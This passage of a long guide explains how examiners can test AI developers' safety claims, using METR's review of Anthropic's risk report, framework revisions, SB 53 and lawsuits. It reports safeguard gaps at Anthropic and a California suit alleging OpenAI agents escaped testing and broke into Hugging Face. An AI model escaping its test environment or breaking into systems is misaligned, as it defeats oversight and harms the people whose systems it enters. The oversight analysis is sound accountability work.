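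| The people who decided saw the full results and were free to refuse | Organisational | They once refused a model, and the refusal held | An executive overruled them, or their summary left out a warning |

The claim is literally true as long as the company's list is complete, the models met the conditions and the decisions came first. A company could satisfy all three premises with a trivial test and a reviewer who always approves. Whether the claim should reassure anyone depends on the remaining premises. An examiner should report on those separately, because otherwise the company can fairly object that it never promised them.

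Long lists of premises also lower confidence in a claim faster than people expect. If the six premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

The word "every" makes the example claim easy to refute and hard to confirm, because a single exception disproves it. Suppose a company used 40 models internally and two skipped the gate. An examiner who picked ten at random and checked them perfectly would have a 56% chance of seeing neither. Checking a sample can support the claim that most models passed, but to confirm that every model passed, the examiner would have to check them all and have some way of knowing that the list of models is complete.

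### Rival explanations and missing evidence

For each piece of evidence, the examiner writes down alternatives to the obvious explanation. A sign-off dated the day before staff gained access might mean that the review finished in time. It might also mean that someone filled in the form a week later and backdated it, or that the sign-off covers an earlier version of the model. An alternative explanation can also favour the company. If an access log begins three days before the sign-off, staff might have used the model before the review was finished, but the early entries could also come from safety testers, who had to run the model to test it. For each alternative, the examiner requests a record that could help check it: the form's edit history, the version number of the reviewed model or the names of the accounts in the log.

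The examiner also has to decide in advance what counts as "could not be checked". One workable rule for the example is to give a premise this verdict if the only evidence for it is the company's own statement, or if the company supplies a record but no way to test whether it is complete. Without a rule set in advance, a friendly examiner will tend to treat a gap in the evidence as a pass, and a hostile one will tend to treat it as a cover-up.

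A refusal to hand over records is usually weak evidence, because companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy and refuse many requests out of habit. It is stronger evidence if the company has already shown the same kind of record for a different model.

### Four abstraction errors

An examiner can check every premise properly and still be checking the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. Their term "abstraction error" covers mistaking a part of a company for the whole.

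Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one elsewhere. Developers run many variants at once, including research models, preview builds for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on Claude. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone testing the public product could have found its filters working without discovering this gap. Anthropic's own risk report in February did not cover the platforms, and the company has since revised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low.

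Configuration drift occurs when the system people use is no longer the one that was tested, even though the underlying model is the same. Brundage and colleagues give examples such as enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. In the release-gate example, a model might pass on Monday without internet access, and on Thursday a team might connect it to the internet and the company's code. The sign-off would still be genuine, so an examiner should compare the settings recorded at the test with those in use today.

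A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single conversation may still help when the request is split across several conversations, or when other software lets it take a long series of actions with tools. Two models may pass safety checks separately, after which a team has one write code and the other approve it, so that no person reads the code before it runs. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk from a worrying model low. In both cases, the examiner has to test the assembled system.

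Boundary mismatch is the mistake of checking security in one part of a company when the weak point is in another. A developer may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored models exposed. A thief who copies a model can then run it without the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen. A less dramatic case came to light at Anthropic in April 2026, after an outside tip. As The Next Web describes it, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them for work nobody had assigned. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking filters for biology. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. It says that nobody took the models themselves or accessed customer data.

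### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Social scientists use process tracing to work out what caused a particular event from the traces it left. They sort the evidence with four tests, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named.

A straw in the wind makes the claim slightly more or less likely but doesn't settle it. A true claim should pass a hoop test, so failing one counts seriously against the claim, but many false claims pass too. A smoking gun is evidence that would hardly ever exist if the claim were false, so finding one strongly supports the claim. Not finding one means little, because most true claims have no such evidence. A doubly decisive test settles whether the claim is true.

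The tests differ in two probabilities: how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The table uses invented figures for a single model and starts from a 50% chance that the model passed the gate before staff used it.

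| Test | Evidence | Likelihood if the claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Chance the claim is true if the evidence turns up | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A reviewer remembers the review as careful | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | A sign-off record exists | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | A support ticket shows that an employee asked for the model early and had to wait for the review | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
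| Doubly decisive | A complete access log, which the release team cannot edit, shows no ordinary use before the sign-off | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

A developer is most likely to offer the sign-off record, but in this example it raises the chance only from 50% to 61%, because most careless companies would have one too. An examiner would learn far more from its absence. An examiner with little time should therefore ask early for records that a company would struggle to produce if its claim were false.

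The tests also apply to evidence against the claim. A message in which a manager says the safety tests can wait until after the rollout would be a smoking gun for a skipped gate. But most companies that skip a gate will not have written such a message, so an examiner who searches for one and finds nothing has learned little.

Missing evidence counts only if the examiner would have expected to find it. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters on the contractor platforms also disabled the logging, so the absence of alerts was equally likely whether or not anyone had misused the models (a likelihood ratio of 1) and should not have changed anyone's mind. Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, and The Next Web reports that it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams,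 and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review is much better evidence than the absence of alerts, though it depends on how reliably one Claude model can recognise dangerous requests to another.

### Sources that share an origin

Likelihood ratios are most useful when several sources agree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an examiner starts at even odds on the claim that the review finished before staff got the model. An engineer and a document from another team both say it did, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two are independent, the odds become 1 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the document's author just asked the engineer, the document adds nothing, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

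Most real cases fall in between. For example, the author may have asked the engineer and also glanced at the log. The ratio for the document, once the engineer's account is known, might then be 1.5, which gives 82%.

Triangulation means checking a finding against independent sources. This is harder at an AI developer than it looks, because a system card, a blog post, a briefing for officials and a newspaper story can all go back to one internal slide. The best protection is to ask the people behind each source how they know. Shared mistakes also suggest a common origin, since two people who worked separately are unlikely to get the same date wrong.

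Such sums look more precise than they are, because the ratios are judgements. If the ratio for each of the two independent sources could be anywhere between 2 and 5, the answer could range from 80% to 96%. The starting point matters as well. Someone who began with a 20% chance that the claim was true would reach only 69% after the same two sources with a ratio of 3 each. Still, estimating the ratios makes an examiner ask how often this evidence would turn up if the claim were false, which is easy to forget when a company has just supplied reassuring documents.

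### METR's review of a claim about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development (R&D) was "very low". The company was concerned that AI able to do most research work could upset the balance of power between countries, or lead to humanity losing control if the AI had dangerous goals. The argument had two main premises. The first was that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was not close to fully automating R&D in key fields, with AI research serving as an early indicator for the rest. The second was that this was enough to consider the risk low for now.

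The first premise had five listed sources of evidence, but four of them gave it little support. On one of Anthropic's internal sets of research tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so the set could no longer measure improvement. On the other it scored 0.613, which no longer ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, because that required a score under 0.6. The model solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard software problems, and Anthropic had low confidence in its finding that the pace of progress was steady. For the fifth source, Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

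METR began its formal review on 6 March. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of Anthropic's research, and the survey questions, with details of how it had followed up on the answers. The two sides could discuss the material in a shared chat channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the results in May. Brundage and colleagues had counted an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

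In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed each major claim for adequacy of information (whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly), analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supported the claim and Anthropic was honest about how strong that reasoning was), and agreement (whether METR believed the claim, based on any evidence). METR could therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

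| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
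| The same would be true if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR's most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could have published the same result whether all 16 people put the chance at 45% or at zero. That isn't enough to support calling the risk of a catastrophe "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting staff enter any percentage.

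The final answers also differed from the initial ones. Five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest option, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations, and people may be less willing to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. The survey's wording also favoured less alarming answers. Staff read at the top that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher risk category, and the heading over the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

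METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials had found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's survey, the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. Six months later, with stronger models in use, Anthropic said that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. The two measures differ, since people can work faster without getting computing time for their experiments any sooner, but the gap still gives some reason to be cautious about what staff report.

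One of the five people Anthropic contacted never answered the question directly. Anthropic judged that the person was "clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR wanted Anthropic to report instead that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one had not directly answered. According to METR's (2026) summary, the original version of the review described this as a significant issue with the information Anthropic had provided. An agreed rule for missing answers would have prevented this small error.

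The other faults were in the premises. Anthropic had assumed, without giving an argument, that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence. It also pointed out that progress could become dangerously fast without full automation, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers would not have detected this, however well it was done.

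METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR was right to look beyond the company. Most of the non-public evidence came from Anthropic, so the documents provided less independent support than their number suggests, whereas METR's tests were a separate source. The lack of public reports is only a weak hoop test, because a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. Neither kind of evidence shows that Anthropic's reasoning was good enough in February, before the later tests and the months of public use.

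Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review and to redact sensitive material, but did neither. The criticism is more believable because the company could have blocked it, but a favourable review published on the same terms would deserve less trust. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a separate pilot in which the participating companies could not block METR's industry-level report.

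METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report and recommends the original. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the statement about the missing answer and add the survey's word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These changes would fix the description of the survey but not its design. In August, according to a news item carried by the investment platform Webull (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as "low" but said it was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold by then, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

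## Working from public records

METR saw the details of Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic agreed to show them, but outsiders don't need a developer's permission to read its old policies, its suppliers' stock-market filings or the exhibits in a lawsuit against it. These records are incomplete, and developers wrote many of them with the public in mind. But some contain things a company would have preferred to keep private, and any reader can check the examiner's interpretation against the same document.

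### Comparing versions of a safety framework

When developers revise a safety framework, they tend to announce what they added, but a reader can't see from the new version alone what they dropped. An examiner therefore keeps a dated copy of every version and checks whether the new text keeps, narrows, moves or omits each commitment in the old one. The examiner can spot changes such as "we will" becoming "we recommend" more easily by splitting each commitment into who must act, what triggers the action, what exceptions apply and who decides.

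Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test case because the company keeps old versions online. Its page of current and prior versions includes a "redline" (a copy with the changes marked) for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed far more than the others. Outsiders had to compare version 3.0 with the previous version themselves, though a redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable.

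In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But Anthropic said in 2023 that it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In October 2024, it added a footnote saying that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

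Version 3.0 removed the general commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed that it would no longer abide by its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when development outpaced its safety measures. Semafor reported at the time that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry first and places commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix. The new version also adds sections on regular risk reports and on how outside reviewers are to examine them.

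Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken a commitment, and some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics also argue that if the commitment had always depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have written that at the start.

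The old versions settle part of this argument. The commitment was never wholly unconditional, and the 2024 footnote explicitly mentioned competitors. But it covered only a rival that had already become dangerous or was about to, and it came with conditions. In version 3.0, competition became a general reason not to pause. The critics are therefore right that the change was large, though some overstate how firm the original commitment was.

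Comparing versions can't establish why a company changed its mind. Anthropic published version 3.0 in the same month as the risk report in which it acknowledged that one of its research tests no longer ruled out a model equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Dated drafts would help show whether the two were connected, but they aren't public.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four times in the five months after it. Anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy on a given day has to find the version in force on that day.

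### Checking promises against releases

California has given some of these promises legal force. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, the largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

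SB 53 binds a developer to whatever its framework currently contains. A company can escape a commitment by deleting it and publishing its reasons, so the law makes comparing versions of a framework more useful.

To check a promise against a release, an examiner lists each commitment with the date it took effect, then looks up the next model's release date, its system card and the date the card was published. The card should report every test and safeguard that the developer's framework required on the release date. In 2023, for example, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report with each significant new model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It described the March version as experimental, so whether the card was late depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI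 published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

The first public dispute of this kind under SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched the model. The two disagreed about when OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project made its case entirely from public documents, but its claim remains an accusation by an advocacy group.

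Public records can't always show whether a developer has kept a promise. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the pledge and had to rely on people with knowledge of the team, who told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power.

### Filings, job advertisements, departures and information requests

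Private companies disclose little, but the firms they deal with may have to disclose more. When the chipmaker Cerebras applied to go public, its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission revealed that Altman and other current and former OpenAI leaders held stakes in Cerebras while OpenAI was buying from it. ArcaMax reports that EyesOnOpenAI, an advocacy coalition, called this "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to California's attorney general. The filing is good evidence that the stakes existed, but it doesn't show that anyone broke OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, because an executive may have declared the stake and stayed out of the decision. An examiner would need the board's minutes to establish whether the policy was broken.

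Nonprofits in the United States also file public tax returns, which an examiner can compare from year to year, as with safety frameworks. In its return for 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, it left out "safely". The change is only a slight hint of a shift in priorities, since a lawyer might have shortened the sentence for unrelated reasons.

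Job advertisements and staff departures can reveal changes that a company hasn't announced. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his post as head of Preparedness, the team that assesses severe risks from its models. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the team by the following spring. OpenAI announced neither change. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. These records suggest that nobody had held the post, at least under that title, for some months. They don't show whether the work suffered, but an examiner could compare the system cards from before, during and after the gap, and interview the people who left.

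A count of departures means little without a comparison. If ten safety researchers leave a company in a year, the examiner needs to know how many it had, whether it replaced those who left, and how many engineers left in the same period. Staff at AI companies change jobs often, and rivals offer them a lot of money.

Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, so outsiders can use them to get records about a developer only from the officials it deals with. Vaughan could get the shuttle's risk assessments this way because NASA was a federal agency. Requests about an AI developer would probably go to the American and British government institutes that test models, and the useful records are testing agreements, meeting agendas and correspondence. A request that names a model and a range of dates is harder to refuse as too broad. Agencies in both countries have 20 working days to respond,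 though they often take longer. They can withhold trade secrets and other commercial information. California's public records law also exempts the incident reports that developers file under SB 53.

### Documents that a court can compel

A lawsuit can produce records that a company would not volunteer. In the stage called discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath in a deposition. Some of this material later becomes public as exhibits or testimony.

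Court records differ greatly in how much they prove. A complaint contains unproven allegations. Sworn testimony is evidence, and a witness who lies risks prosecution, but witnesses can be mistaken or have interests of their own. A finding is a conclusion that a court or investigator reaches after weighing the evidence. News reports often don't distinguish between allegations, testimony and findings.

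#### Musk v. OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board published no evidence, and he returned five days later after employees protested. Much of what outsiders now know comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. Musk accused the company and Altman of abandoning its charitable purpose.

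In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, dated 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirms that he wrote a 52-page memo, which included screenshots, and sent it to the independent directors of OpenAI's board while he was the company's chief scientist and a board member. He accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he did not show Altman the memo because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Many of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

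Murati herself testified at the trial by video. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal.

Murati and Sutskever are only partly independent sources, because Sutskever relied on Murati for much of the memo. Both have since founded companies that compete with OpenAI. Still, they were senior insiders, and their sworn testimony is strong evidence that the board acted on complaints from the executives who worked most closely with Altman. OpenAI argued that Musk's suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor. That is a reason to be careful with Musk's claims, but not to dismiss a memo written before he sued.

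This testimony is less informative about safety. *The Optimist* (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board an internal safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, but that when the board member Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found the panel had approved only one. If accurate, this is a specific and serious case of a false claim about release approval, but the account is journalism, and a reader can't check most of its sources.

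The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for a special committee of the board, reached a finding that favours OpenAI. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary. Both accounts may be true, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told them about safety reviews, without thinking any product is dangerous. Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so a verdict in it could not decide whether the board had been right.

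#### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but may not have first-hand knowledge. The complaint calls the intrusion the "predictable result" of an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the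 state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If staff saw the signs and carried on, that would support the allegation about culture. If nobody saw them, the cause may have been poor monitoring, which could exist even in a company that cared about safety. The best public evidence for the state's view is an admission, also reported by NPR, that OpenAI had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. To judge whether culture was the cause, an examiner would want to know when the researchers asked for the monitoring, who turned them down and why.

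According to the suit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more incidents than it had disclosed publicly. This admission deserves more weight than the state's inferences, although outsiders have only the state's account of it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a database. Without OpenAI's definition of losing control and the number of test runs, outsiders can't calculate a rate or compare it with another developer's.

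OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports him saying that since July OpenAI has, among other things, published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework to identify agents that depart from their instructions. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe.

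The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief investigators many times without handing over the records needed to check what it told them.

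No court has ruled on any of this. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so the orders to change its practices and surrender profits matter more. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

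Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for its account of several incidents. An examiner who counted both the news stories and the complaint as evidence for those incidents would count the same reporting twice.

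### Public scorecards

Several organisations grade AI developers using public records. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks, and researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The table shows the December 2025 editions of all three, which predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and the Hugging Face intrusion.

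| Scorecard | Subject | Indicators and weights | Graders | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of eight companies | 35 indicators in six domains, with each domain counting equally | Eight outside experts, who give letter grades | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, all others D or D− |
| SaferAI's ratings | The published frameworks of twelve companies | 65 criteria in four areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk | SaferAI's researchers | Scores from 8% to 35% |
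| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose about their main models | 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each | University researchers | Average 40; IBM highest at 95; xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 |

The average score on the transparency index fell to 40 from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop probably reflects new, more demanding indicators and the addition of secretive companies, so the drop doesn't show that every developer became less open.

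Weights matter because the indicators measure different things. Suppose a company earns an A (4 points) in four domains that graders judge mainly from documents, and a D (1 point) in two that depend on how its models behave. With equal weights it averages 3.0, a B. If the last two domains counted double, it would average 2.5.

Critics of these scorecards usually object that they measure what companies disclose, not what they do. The transparency index is designed to measure disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 means that it publishes a lot about its models and is not a safety grade. SaferAI grades the content of the frameworks, so a company could score well with a policy that its staff ignore. The AI Safety Index is broader, and its domain on current harms includes results from model tests, but most of its evidence still comes from what companies publish or tell the graders.

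Later events support the objection. When Anthropic had the highest overall score in the AI Safety Index in December 2025, its biological-weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms, and no grader working from public records could have known. OpenAI came second, seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. These cases don't show that the rankings were wrong, though. Outsiders know the filters were off because Anthropic disclosed it, and a developer with a D may have had worse failures that it never reported or never noticed. Ranking developers by known incidents would also penalise those that disclose them.

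Examiners can therefore reasonably treat a good grade like passing a hoop test, since a careful developer would probably get one, but a careless developer with good writers might too. A poor grade is more informative, especially on a single indicator. SaferAI's researchers found that almost no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, or named the capabilities at which it would pause development. These gaps in the documents also limit what anyone can check about conduct. If a company never wrote down the point at which it would stop, even an examiner with full access to its records could not establish whether it had passed that point.

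## Interviewing and surveying staff

Staff may remember things their company never wrote down, such as who argued against a release or which test a team dropped to meet a launch date. Interviews are good for learning how a decision was made, while surveys are better for learning how many people have had the same experience.

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed technology workers for years. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of "responsible AI" work on subjects from fairness and privacy to safety. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Deng and colleagues conclude that staff now know more about responsible AI and that the work has become more routine, but that many lack training and support from their organisations.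 The review covers industry in general, so these findings may not hold for teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia, so they offer little guidance on Chinese developers.

### Whom to approach

Starting from a decision usually works better than starting from an organisation chart. For a disputed release, the examiner lists everyone who ran a test, wrote a summary, attended the review or signed the approval, then looks for people to interview in each group.

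| Group | What they may know first-hand | What may slant their account |
|---|---|---|
| Current safety staff | Test results, dropped tests and the warnings they wrote | Loyalty to colleagues, or a wish for more resources |
| Product managers and engineers | Launch dates, and what a delay would have cost | Pay or promotion that depends on launches |
| Former staff | Events up to the day they left | Their reason for leaving, a job with a rival, or shares they still hold |
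| Board members | What management told the board | Their own legal responsibility for oversight |
| Contractors | Daily practice on systems that employees rarely use | Insecure work and a narrow view of the company |

Contractors are easy to overlook, but some of Anthropic's might have been able to notice the missing biological-weapons filters before the company did. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an older study of AI ethics staff at eight technology companies, searched LinkedIn for profile headings such as "responsible AI" and found that contractors and volunteers played a significant part in the work. It left out legal and policy teams to focus on the people closest to the products. Someone examining a release gate would want to include the lawyers, who may have advised on what the safety framework required.

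An examiner who speaks only to safety staff will hear mostly about obstacles. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another older study, reports 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics workers at technology companies. Four were with machine-learning staff who didn't work on ethics, because the researchers wanted to hear from the people ethics workers had to deal with. The researchers told participants that they were interested in barriers to ethics work, which probably encouraged people to bring them up.

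### How referrals skew a sample

Few employees of AI companies answer messages from strangers, so interviewers often rely on snowball sampling, in which each person they interview suggests others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview in August or September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously. The interviewers found seven of the 25 through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts.

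People tend to recommend people they get on with. If the first two interviewees resigned over the same launch, the friends they recommend will probably tell a similar story, and an examiner may mistake one circle of friends for the whole company. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who "might have a different angle, or disagree", but almost everyone they approached had some connection to the subject. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This is not surprising, because the interviewers had recruited partly by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion", and it doesn't show what AI researchers in general think.

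Interview samples can also leave out whole camps. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024. Many of the experts criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential early organisation in the field, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

An examiner can reduce these problems by starting separate chains of referrals in different departments and limiting how many names they take from any one person. Recording who recommended whom also helps, because matching accounts of an event from three people in separate chains are better evidence than those from six people in one chain.

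### Asking about decisions

Senior people at frontier developers give a lot of interviews and have ready answers to general questions. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in August 2019, shortly after it created a for-profit company within the nonprofit. In PBS's *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, she recalls that when she asked executives and employees to explain the mission, they insisted it had not changed.

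It is harder to prepare an answer about a particular decision. For the invented claim that every model passed a release gate before internal use, an interviewer might pick one model and ask:

- When did you first hear that staff could use it, and who told you?
- Which test results had you seen by then?
- Who could have said no, and did anyone try?
- What did you do next?
- Who would remember this differently?

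The interviewer should also ask whether the person saw what they describe or heard about it from someone else. Asking a few questions whose answers the interviewer already knows gives some idea of how accurate and candid the person is.

The House Transportation Committee used this approach when it investigated Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety". In a later interview, committee staff asked Michael Teal, the aircraft's former chief project engineer, about MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down before both crashes. They asked whether, when he approved MCAS, he had known that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and that Boeing knew the result could be catastrophic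 if a pilot took ten seconds to react. Teal confirmed that he had known none of this, an answer far more informative than Muilenburg's general assurance.

### Checking accounts against a dated timeline

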